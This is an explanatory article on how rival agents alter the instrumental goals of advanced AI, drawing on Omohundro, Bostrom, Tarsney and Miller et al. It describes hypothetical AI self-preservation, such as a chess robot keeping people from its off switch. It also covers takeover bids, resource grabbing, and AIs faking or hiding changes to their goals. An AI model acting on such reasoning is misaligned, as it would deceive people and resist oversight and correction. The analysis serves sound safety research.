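# How the presence of rivals changes the instrumental goals of advanced AI

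## What are convergent instrumental goals, singletons and multipolar worlds?

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different aims will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, gathering resources and gaining power. AI safety researchers use it to argue that an advanced AI could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile purpose. The argument usually assumes a single AI that has become more powerful than every competitor. But several companies and countries are building advanced AI, and their systems may end up roughly equal in power to one another and to people. An agent with rivals may have different intermediate goals from an unchallenged one, because it has to consider retaliation, can gain from trade and alliances, and may need protection that an unchallenged agent could do without.

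A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else the agent values. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, used the example of a robot whose final goal is to play chess. Several instrumental goals follow from that one. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has reason to keep people away from the off switch, even though nobody programmed it to care about survival. It also has reason to get faster hardware, which would improve its play, and copies of itself on other machines would be useful as well.

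### The instrumental convergence thesis

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument starts from self-improvement. A system has a strong reason to make its own software more efficient, because it benefits from the change for the rest of its existence. But a careless rewrite could change its goals, and its future behaviour would then work against what it now values. It therefore has reason to study itself closely, state its goals explicitly and guard that statement against tampering. The natural form for the statement is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

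In his talk, Omohundro pointed out that competitors have an incentive to find inconsistencies in an agent's preferences and profit from them, which pushes everyone toward more consistent behaviour. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to go further and repair weaknesses that no competitor had yet exploited. On his account, rivals speed up a process that a careful enough AI would go through anyway.

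The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that achieving any of several things would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

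His paper pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis alone would make advanced AI very hard to predict. Convergence makes it somewhat more predictable, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent's final goal can still guess several of its instrumental goals, though not how it would pursue them.

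Bostrom's list has five entries:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal.
- Goal preservation, because a future self with different final goals would stop working for the present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and information lead to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
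- Resources, because matter, energy and computing power are of use in almost any project.

Most of these goals can be grouped under power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that a dead agent has no power, and that resources, information and better reasoning all increase an agent's power. He also proposes a precise definition of "convergent". Suppose an agent's final goals are drawn at random, with no bias toward any particular outcome. An instrumental goal is convergent if that agent, assuming it is rational about means, is more likely than not to pursue it. Researchers have built formal measures of power on similar ideas. Whether power itself is convergent remains contested. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim, but he cites the philosopher Gallow, who accepts some convergent goals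 and doubts that power-seeking is one of them.

Bostrom himself warned that the presence of other powerful agents could bring important qualifications to his examples.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The clearest case of an agent without rivals is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

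A singleton could be a single machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. If enough agents adopt a moral code that tells them to favour others who follow it, and they can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders gain by joining and the code may spread to everyone. The result is a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole world. A world government with independent space colonies within reach would not be a singleton, because the colonies could still challenge it.

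A singleton may also contain many agents with separate goals, much as a liberal democracy does. The number of AIs therefore doesn't determine whether a world is a singleton. A million AIs would live in a singleton if they were all under one binding and enforceable agreement, while two AIs with no such agreement would not. *What is an AI singleton?*, a page from an AI safety textbook, uses the narrower term "AI singleton" for an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. The standard arguments about instrumental goals mostly concern this narrower case, but Bostrom's broader concept matters because it includes the possibility that many agents end their rivalry by agreement.

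To create a singleton by force, an agent would need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it take complete control. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might no longer be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. An AI might be able to cause a catastrophe, or credibly threaten one, without being able to rule afterwards, because a ruler also has to withstand later attacks.

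Even a very capable AI might have no decisive strategic advantage. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), very advanced AI could plausibly give its owner such an advantage over competitors who have only current systems, yet fail to give one over competitors who are slightly behind. If AI progress comes in small steps and competitors keep up, no single step has to be decisive.

### Multipolar worlds

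A multipolar world is one in which several agents have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest, though usage varies. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, require only that no single AI or agent takes over the world, which would also cover a future where AI stays weak. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mean, more specifically, a world in which several superintelligent AIs shape the future by cooperating or fighting. They expect such systems, if autonomous, to leave little influence to anyone else. The difference matters because humans are among the powers in only some multipolar worlds.

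Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, describes a sliding scale. At one end, a single AI stands above humanity and everything else. Wealth and ownership mean little there, because anyone who holds property keeps it only as long as the AI allows. Money is an example of an instrumental goal that depends on the presence of other agents, because it is useful only if others will accept it and cannot simply be overruled.

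Further along the scale, a small number of distinct AIs exist in a semi-stable balance, which Millidge calls an "AI-oligopoly". Each AI has to consider the others individually, since one rival's decision to arm or form an alliance can greatly change the situation for the rest, so game theory is well suited to this case. The far end of the scale is a "fully diluted" world with a vast number of AIs. Hardly any single AI affects the outcome there, and markets and natural selection mostly determine what happens, so economics and evolutionary theory are more suitable.

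The real world could easily be messier than any point on that scale. A few leading AIs might coexist with thousands of weaker ones, with governments that command armies, and with companies that own the data centres. An AI could dominate most of these actors individually and still have to guard against a coalition of them.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one agent. Software can copy itself, and ten thousand copies with the same final goal may behave much like a single agent. Bostrom suggests that, for some purposes, it would make more sense to distinguish such systems by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Two large groups of copies with opposed goals would then look more like two rival agents than like thousands of separate ones.

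### Payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

Working out what an agent should do among rivals requires some game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an agent's final goals, counting everything the agent values.

Suppose two equally strong AIs share a data centre. One plays chess, the other calculates digits of pi, and neither cares about the other's project. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep to its half of the machines or try to grab the rest. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one grabs while the other holds back, the grabber gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both grab, the struggle wastes most of the computing and each gets 1.

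| | Pi AI holds back | Pi AI grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Chess AI holds back** | 3 for each | Chess 0, pi 5 |
| **Chess AI grabs** | Chess 5, pi 0 | 1 for each |

If the pi AI holds back, the chess AI gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by holding back. If the pi AI grabs, the chess AI gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by holding back. Grabbing is better in both cases, so the chess AI does not need to guess what its rival will do. The pi AI can reason in the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both grab and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

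Mutual grabbing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If one AI held back while the other kept grabbing, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint would give each AI 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either AI could get 5 by grabbing instead. An equilibrium can therefore leave every player worse off than another outcome would.

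The two AIs are rivals, but their interests are not completely opposed. Their payoffs add up to 6 if both hold back, 5 if one grabs, and 2 if both grab. In a constant-sum game the total never changes, so one player's gain is always another's loss. For example, if the AIs cared only about their shares of six processors that nothing could damage or add to, moving from an even split to four and two would help one AI as much as it hurt the other, and no division would be better for both than another. In the data centre, by contrast, the AIs have a reason to negotiate, because a fight would destroy four points of their combined payoff.

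The dilemma depends on the AIs being indifferent to each other, meeting only once and being unable to enforce a promise. Suppose an authority can detect grabbing and impose a penalty of 2.5. Against an AI that holds back, grabbing now yields 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from restraint. Against an AI that grabs, it yields −1.5 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from restraint. Each AI therefore does better to hold back whatever the other does. A singleton could impose such a penalty, and Bostrom takes all singletons to share the ability to solve problems of this kind. Different final goals would also remove the dilemma. If each AI valued the other's success as much as its own, it would score every outcome by the total. Restraint would again be best in either case, because it would raise the total from 5 to 6 if the other AI held back and from 2 to 5 if the other grabbed.

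### Three meanings of "power-seeking"

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether rivals make an AI more power-seeking, because "more power-seeking" can refer to at least three quantities.

How much an agent values extra power depends on how far a little more of it would advance the agent's final goals. This value can change over time. For example, a second computer may greatly improve a chess robot's play, but a millionth would add almost nothing.

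Another is how willing an agent is to attempt a takeover, meaning a bid for control that the others could not reverse if it succeeded. Ordinary accumulation, such as earning money or buying hardware, does not count. An agent can value power highly and still have no inclination to attempt a takeover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. In his view, the leading arguments for instrumental convergence do not establish the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. He writes that money would be useful to him, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The example shows that usefulness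 alone proves little about behaviour, but advanced AIs may not have scruples as firm as his. An AI without them might hold back only because its chances of success were poor.

The last quantity is the total effort that all agents in the population spend on gaining and guarding power instead of on their final goals. It can be large even if no agent ever attempts a takeover. Bostrom makes the same point about arms races, which use up resources even when they do not end in war.

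Rivals may push these quantities in different directions. Suppose one AI controls 100 units of computing power, far more than anyone else, and spends 5 of them on security. It could take over whenever it liked. Now suppose two equal AIs that distrust each other split the same 100 units, and each spends 20 of its 50 on security. Extra power is more valuable to both, because it protects what they already have. A takeover is unlikely to succeed, so both are less willing to try one. Total spending on power rises from 5 units to 40. These figures are invented, and other assumptions would give other results. For example, an AI that expected its rival to strike first might attempt a takeover at odds it would otherwise refuse.

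## Which instrumental goals change when an AI has rivals?

An AI with rivals would still have reason to pursue all five goals on Bostrom's list, though its motives and methods would often differ. The differences are clearest when we compare a single AI that rules alone with one that lives among several others of roughly equal power. Rivals mostly change how much survival, better thinking, technology and resources are worth to the AI, and how it pursues them. Goal preservation changes more, because an AI that needs partners may gain by altering its final goals.

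### Self-preservation

A singleton and an AI among equals both have reason to stay in existence, so both have to guard against accidents, hardware failure and internal breakdown. The AI among equals also has to guard against opponents who study its defences and look for a way around them.

An advanced software agent might care little about any particular body or running program, since it could move to other hardware or make exact duplicates. Backups would protect a singleton against loss while using few resources. If an AI has rivals, however, they could steal its backups. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that AI agents may be able to base their actions on one another's source code. A rival with a stolen copy could run it to find out how the original would respond to a threat or an offer. An AI with rivals might therefore keep fewer copies than a singleton would,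 or use more resources to guard them.

### Cognitive enhancement

Better reasoning helps with almost any goal, but it uses time, storage and computing power, so improving it is not always worthwhile. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, an AI with reliable expert advisers might need little knowledge of its own. Relying on advisers is safer for a singleton than for an AI whose advisers may be working for a competitor.

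Bostrom argues that cognitive enhancement is most valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. Such an agent might gain a decisive strategic advantage and shape the whole future, but it isn't a singleton yet and may have competitors close behind. Once it has secured that advantage, more intelligence still helps, but it no longer has to outpace competitors. If several AIs are already superintelligent, the reason to hurry is also gone, unless one of them can still pull far enough ahead to take control.

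Rivals also affect which flaws an AI has reason to fix. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom observes that an agent who expects no such bookmaker loses little by staying inconsistent, and saves some effort. This roughly describes a singleton, but not an AI with clever rivals. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to repair its flaws in advance, but even he made an exception for repairs that would take too many resources.

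An AI among equals may prefer not to know some things. In the standard model, information never has negative value, because an agent can ignore whatever doesn't help. Bostrom notes that this assumes other agents can't see into the agent's mind. If they can, the agent may be safer not knowing. For example, a blackmailer gains nothing by sending threats to an AI that visibly deletes them unread. Hadfield and Koh suggest that an AI might choose not to store new data for similar strategic reasons, which an agent on its own wouldn't have.

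### Technology

A superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that helps it shape the world as it prefers. Bostrom expects this to include molecular manufacturing and self-replicating spacecraft, known as von Neumann probes. He also says a singleton might not develop a technology that it has no use for, that would take too many resources, that its final goals rule out, or that it has previously bound itself not to develop. A world government unsure of its own stability might avoid tools that would help rebels, or weapons that would make its collapse more destructive.

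Unwanted arms races are a major reason for invention today, since states develop some weapons only because they fear that others will. Bostrom notes that this reason would not apply to a singleton. It would still apply to an AI among equals, which may have to build a weapon that serves its final goal only by protecting the AI from somebody else's weapon.

An AI with rivals may also want to hold back other agents' technology. Handloom weavers opposed mechanised looms because they expected to lose their livelihoods, even though they knew the machines were more efficient. Bostrom uses this example to show that one agent's improvement can harm another. By the same logic, an AI could have reason to obstruct a rival's research even when that research would make the world richer overall.

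Conflict might also change how an AI designs itself. Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, expects a single entity to organise itself as a compact, energy-efficient structure. Entities in conflict would instead make themselves as complicated as possible, so that competitors waste resources on sensing and modelling them. He calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction". It might help a weaker AI, because some problems are probably much easier to pose than to solve, so it could present a stronger rival with puzzles that take too many resources to solve. The waste would also give all sides an incentive to agree on peaceful coexistence.

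### Resources

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have reason to acquire more than a modest amount of resources even if it had no competitors. People gather much of their wealth for social reasons, such as status, friends and influence, but a superintelligence could have other uses for resources. Extra matter and energy could give it more computing power, backup systems and stronger defences. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect that planet or to calculate better ways of running it. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, as long as it had nothing better to do with them.

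Expansion would also take few resources, since one successful self-replicating probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. An impatient AI might still expand, because discounting the future reduces the value of the resources it later spends as well as those it later gains. For example, a probe might use resources worth 1 unit and bring in resources worth 3 units, both valued at the time of launch. If the AI postpones the launch until it values everything a thousand times less, these values fall to 0.001 and 0.003, so the probe is still worth sending.

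When an AI has rivals, one of them may already have claimed the resources it is after. If the AI in this example has a one-in-four chance of finding them unclaimed, its expected return is 0.75 units, which is less than the probe requires. Bostrom allows that a late starter may have no colonisation opportunities at all. His prediction of unlimited acquisition applies to singletons, and an AI with equally powerful rivals could rationally stop much earlier. But while the resources are still unclaimed, rivals give an AI a reason to expand sooner. A singleton can postpone most of its expansion without losing it, but an AI with rivals may find that they have taken the resources while it waited.

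### Goal preservation and its exceptions

For software agents, Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival, since a duplicate with the same final goals could carry on the work. A singleton should therefore guard its final goals closely, although philosophers dispute this. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. If this is right, instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. But an AI may still keep them because of how it makes decisions. If it decides whether to switch its goal from making paperclips to making thumbtacks by forecasting the number of paperclips, the switch will nearly always look bad.

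Bostrom lists four circumstances in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. Two could arise for a singleton. It might have a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming compassionate, or storing part of its utility function might use more resources than that part is likely to be worth. The other two require other agents. Those agents may care what the AI wants, so it might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate them. They may also refuse to deal with an AI they can't trust, in which case it could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let them verify the change.

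Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, examine when an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities or more, would change its own utility function. An AGI should do so only if it expects the change to better satisfy its present utility function. This usually requires that the AGI cares how others will treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent would not need to care how others treated it, so it would probably leave its utility function unchanged.

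An AGI can serve its original goal better by adopting a different one when other agents respond to the goal itself. In that case, keeping the old goal and imitating the behaviour that the new one would produce isn't enough. Imagine an AGI that wants paperclips and expects to make 100 of them working alone. If it pooled factories with an AGI that wants thumbtacks, each would get 160 of its favourite product. But each expects the other to seize everything once it is strong enough, and promises don't help because each would still gain by breaking them. If both visibly change their utility functions to value the two products equally, they can trust each other and pool their factories. The first AGI then cares less about paperclips but gets 60 more of them than it would have made alone.

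Self-modification can make deals between rivals possible, but it can also wreck them when agents change their goals to bargain harder. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get it from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will both leave with nothing. Hadfield and Koh see the same danger when people choose the preferences of AIs that bargain for them. If everyone picks a stubborn negotiator, the result could be a race to the bottom that destroys what they were bargaining over.

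A series of goal changes could also end badly by an AGI's original goals, even if each change is sensible when the AGI makes it. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AGIs now share a goal that values both objects, and they meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks might be worth having no paperclips at all. The paperclip AGI could have protected itself by committing at the start to accept only changes that also served its earlier goals. But the thumbtack AGI would worry that a later change could erase its partner's new fondness for thumbtacks, and would trust its partner less if its partner's old goals left an easy way to do so.

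### Would competition give AIs the same final goals?

Miller and colleagues go on to a more extreme environment, which they call hyper-competitive. It has four features:

- Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AGI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- All of them have access to the same technology.
- They do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

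In their example, each AGI meets one randomly chosen other every day in a game that resembles a prisoner's dilemma. AGIs can reliably agree to cooperate only if their utility functions visibly favour cooperating with anyone who shows the same intent. Let p be the share of its utility function that an AGI devotes to influencing others in such ways, which leaves 1 − p for everything else it values. A higher p brings in more resources. An AGI at 0.50 will lose ground to a neighbour at 0.51, much as people prefer the ally who cares slightly more about loyalty. It has to raise its p to catch up or die, its neighbours then have to raise theirs, and p climbs towards 1.

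They compare this to a famine in which a wizard will save only the 70% of residents who injure themselves most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or suffers injuries barely better than death. The residents would do far better with a binding limit on self-injury, just as the AGIs would do better with a maximum value of p.

If one utility function is best at gaining resources in this way, every surviving AGI would end up with nearly that function. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility, and their discussion contains several reasons to doubt it. Visible utility functions would make a limit on p easier to enforce, because others could notice a breach. An AGI might still cheat by making a change that only one neighbour can observe. Even so, the argument assumes that the AGIs don't coordinate, and they would have strong reasons to do so.

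There may also be no single best function. One counterexample has two types of AGI, Aggressive and Passive. In an illustration with invented payoffs, two AGIs dispute 4 units of resources. Two Passive ones split them equally, an Aggressive one takes all 4 from a Passive one, and two Aggressive ones fight and lose 2 each. An AGI does better as Aggressive when its rivals are Passive, because it gets 4 instead of 2, but better as Passive when they are Aggressive, because it gets nothing instead of losing 2. The population settles at half of each type, where both types average 1 unit per dispute.

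Even if the AGIs' goals converged completely, they could still conflict. If each valued its own survival, their utility functions would look identical but they would want incompatible things, whereas AGIs that all valued the same paperclips would share a project. Some of the original goals would probably also remain, because an AGI that started out valuing paperclips would have insisted that any changes to its goals increase the expected number of paperclips. Allies that adopt part of each other's goals also tend to preserve those goals overall, since one AGI puts less weight on paperclips in return for another putting more.

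There is better support for the more modest conclusion that an AGI has some reason to change its goals when it can't ignore other agents, and that a more intelligent AGI will see more ways to gain from doing so. Miller and colleagues present this as a counterexample to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in every environment. They accept a weaker version, which holds that each such combination is possible in some environment.

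### Danaher's objection

The philosopher John Danaher raised a difficulty for all such arguments in a 2014 post for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He found it odd that an agent would change its final goals to secure partners. He thought it more plausible that the agent would keep its old goals "in reserve" and pretend to its partners that it had changed them. He also worried that if final goals change so easily, this weakens Bostrom's other arguments, which seem to assume that goals are stable and overwhelming.

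Miller and colleagues accept much of the point about masks. An AGI would best serve its old goals if it could convince others that those goals had changed when they hadn't. But the others know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Whether the AGI does better by pretending or by really changing depends on the risk of discovery. In the paperclip example, a sincere change brings 160 paperclips. If a successful pretence would bring 200, and a discovered one only 40 because the partner retaliates, pretending is better only when the chance of discovery is below 25%.

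Economists have found the same dependence in models where preferences spread through a population if they bring material success. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that stable outcomes must be efficient when individuals can observe each other's preferences, and must be Nash equilibria of the underlying game when they can't. The chess and pi AIs sharing a data centre would get 3 points each in the first case and 1 point each in the second. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve as well. They found that, under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the data centre, an AI that grabs from one that holds back gets 5 points instead of 3, so the effective cost of deception would have to be more than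 2 points. These models describe selection over many generations, whereas an AI rewriting itself would choose its new goals by forecasting their effects, but it would face the same temptation to deceive.

Much therefore depends on how well AIs could identify each other's goals. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that an agent with a secret ambition can spend most of its time on things that agents with harmless goals would also do, such as learning and gathering resources. Miller and colleagues instead expect an AGI to keep revealing its values to observers of comparable intelligence. If the post is right, rivals would need to inspect an AI's code rather than rely on its behaviour. Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs could submit to a shared program that reports only their utility functions.

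People sometimes win trust through involuntary signals. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that being known to blush when lying can be a great advantage. But signals that win trust also attract imitators. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a signal that is harder to abuse, in which a person visibly hands a decision to an AI that can't cheat. A selfish person can copy this signal only by accepting the same restriction.

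This prevents pretense but lets everyone who kept the option to cheat exploit the sincere user. In Ao and Wu's basic model, selfish people gain, cooperative people become rarer, and use of the restricted AI eventually falls to zero. If people can refuse to deal with users of unrestricted AIs, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the restriction and nobody is exploited. An AI that sincerely changed its goals would need similar protection. It could, for example, cooperate only with AIs that had made a matching change.

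An AGI might also really change its goals but first hide a program that restores the old ones later. Miller and colleagues point out that the changed AGI would no longer want this, so it would search itself for such a program much as it would search for an enemy's virus. They predict two further convergent goals among AGIs that can rewrite themselves: proving that a change is real and preventing its reversal. Both use resources, which makes changing goals less attractive.

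Danaher's objection is strong where AIs can easily hide their goals, and much weaker where they can inspect each other. It doesn't show that a sincere change of goals is incoherent. His other worry has less force, because the incentive to change goals depends on others having enough power to affect the AI. In the most familiar disaster arguments, the AI is already more powerful than anyone who might demand a change. Miller and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't weaken the arguments that AGI is dangerous.

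### Goals that exist only because others do

Rivals also create instrumental goals that a singleton would have little or no reason to pursue. One is a good reputation, because others decide which deals to offer an AI based on how they expect it to behave. Miller and colleagues doubt that reputation alone would be enough to prevent betrayal. An AGI may gain more from a single betrayal than it loses in future deals, and one that can rewrite itself could betray a partner and then regain trust by visibly adopting honesty as a goal. Once AGIs can make such a change, any that doesn't will look suspicious. They compare this to a spell that compels the truth, which everyone would expect an honest defendant to cast before a trial.

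Credible commitment matters because an AI's promises and threats influence others only if they believe it will carry them out. Allies can give an AI strength it lacks alone, but each ally's progress also worries the others. In Miller and colleagues' introductory story, each member of a coalition gets better at finding ways to betray its partners as it gets smarter, so it has to spend many of its new resources on appearing trustworthy, a side effect of cognitive enhancement that a singleton doesn't face.

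To deter rivals, an AI may need to behave in ways that would otherwise make no sense. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI might add a taste for retribution to its utility function, even where revenge leaves it worse off, and then reveal this to potential attackers. An AI could likewise make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but Miller and colleagues observe that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who withholds coffee until the customer pays isn't a blackmailer, though a negotiator who demands $80 out of $100 comes close. An AI that defines blackmail badly might refuse useful deals or be unable to buy off an enemy.

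An AI's need to conceal some facts often conflicts with its need to make others verifiable. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, and if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An AGI that is unable to lie will announce that a strong castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that a castle is weak. If destruction does 10 units of damage and a raid does 3, the honest AGI loses 5 on average. An AGI that everyone knows can lie is always raided and loses 3. But if a raid did 6 units of damage, honesty would be better. An AI among equals must therefore decide which facts to make verifiable and which to hide, and a partner that demands to see its code may learn the hidden facts too.

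Finally, an AI needs to know what its rivals intend. This is harder to infer from their behaviour because AIs with different final goals tend to seek the same resources. A rival that gathers computing power may be planning an attack, preparing a defence or calculating digits of pi. Access to a rival's code or private plans could therefore be more useful to the AI than another data centre.

| Instrumental goal | AI that rules alone | AI among equals |
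|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Guards against accidents and internal breakdown | Also guards against attack and the theft of its copies |
| Goal preservation | Keeps its final goals, with rare exceptions | May change them, or pretend to, in order to influence others |
| Cognitive enhancement | Useful, but no race to be first; harmless flaws can stay | Worth most if a decisive lead is within reach; some ignorance may help |
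| Technology | Perfects tools for shaping the world; avoids those that threaten its stability | Also needs weapons, defences and designs that are hard to analyse |
| Resources | May expand without limit | Has reason to hurry while resources are free; may later find them taken |
| Reputation | Little use | Brings better deals |
| Credible commitment | Little use, except to settle matters within its own order | Makes promises and threats believable |
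| Allies | Not needed | Add strength, but may betray it |
| Deterrence | Needed only against internal threats | Discourages attack and blackmail |
| Concealment | Little use | Hides weaknesses and plans, at some cost in trust |
| Knowledge of rivals' intentions | No rivals to study | Helps it tell defence from preparation for attack |

The middle column describes an AI that knows it has no rivals, but a real AI might never be sure of that. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI in control of the solar system could expect to meet equals elsewhere in the universe, and might consider what its treatment of life on Earth would reveal to them. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might suspect it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which could give it quite different instrumental reasons. He wrote in 2012 that uncertainty about other superintelligences complicates the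 convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understood, and may importantly qualify his examples.

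## Is power still worth pursuing when no agent can hold nearly all of it?

Extra power would help with almost any goal, but an AI may have to give up other things to get it. If nobody knows what the AI wants, it is hard to predict whether it would make that trade. Tarsney examines how much an observer could still predict. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses, but that this is most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a real chance of near-total control, which an AI with equally powerful rivals usually lacks.

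### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses some branches, chance determines the others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might reach. Because the chances are fixed, each strategy gives every outcome a definite probability. These probabilities together are called a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

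The agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A random process that meets three conditions generates its utility function. The process treats all outcomes alike, it gives every pattern of utilities some chance, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney assumes nothing else, so the process could produce mostly agents that like nearly everything or mostly agents that like almost nothing.

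Suppose the agent must choose between two options, and a definition of power ranks one above the other. The definition is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every random process that meets the three conditions.

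The simplest definition is inclusion, where one option offers every lottery that the other offers, and more. For example, an agent might choose between a voucher for tea and a voucher for either tea or coffee. An agent that prefers coffee takes the second voucher. One that prefers tea can get it with either voucher, so it picks at random. If the two preferences are equally likely, and no agent likes both drinks equally, a random agent takes the second voucher 75% of the time. Tarsney proves that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent, because an agent may have no use for the extra options.

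Interiority is more demanding because it requires the better option to extend the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability towards whatever it prefers. In a weak position, for example, three outcomes might each have a probability of 1/3 whatever the agent does. In a strong position, the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, its expected utility is 0.5 in the weak position and 0.625 in the strong one. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes does better in the strong position. Tarsney proves that interiority is absolutely convergent.

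An agent would also take some risk to gain power of this kind. The agent in the example would accept up to a 20% chance of its worst outcome to reach the strong position, since 80% of 0.625 is 0.5.

These results give some support to the more familiar convergent goals. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery. Money, energy and computing power may satisfy interiority if they help with every goal, though Tarsney concedes that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

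The idealisation is less plausible when an AI has rivals. The decision trees contain chance events but no other players. If an AI buys a weapon and its neighbours arm in response, it can no longer live unarmed among unarmed neighbours, even if it never uses the weapon. The old and new positions each offer some lotteries that the other doesn't, so neither includes the other. Tarsney expects that real options will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most choices involve trade-offs.

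He therefore considers looser definitions that ignore which particular outcomes an agent can bring about, because an agent that can guarantee only tea seems as powerful as one that can guarantee only coffee. On these definitions, one option is more powerful than another if it would include the other after we relabel the outcomes.

Relabelling outcomes makes more options comparable but weakens the results. Suppose one option gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second option lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities, in the same order, of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the first option into the first of these lotteries, so the second option counts as more powerful. But any agent that prefers A to B will take the first option, and a random agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A.

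| Definition of "more power" | Weakly convergent | Strictly convergent | Absolutely convergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interiority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inclusion after relabelling | Yes | No | No |
| Interiority after relabelling | Yes | Yes | No |

### Why power can't rank every pair of options

All four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. A complete ranking would be more useful, but Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that there is none in which a random agent always tends to choose the option with more power.

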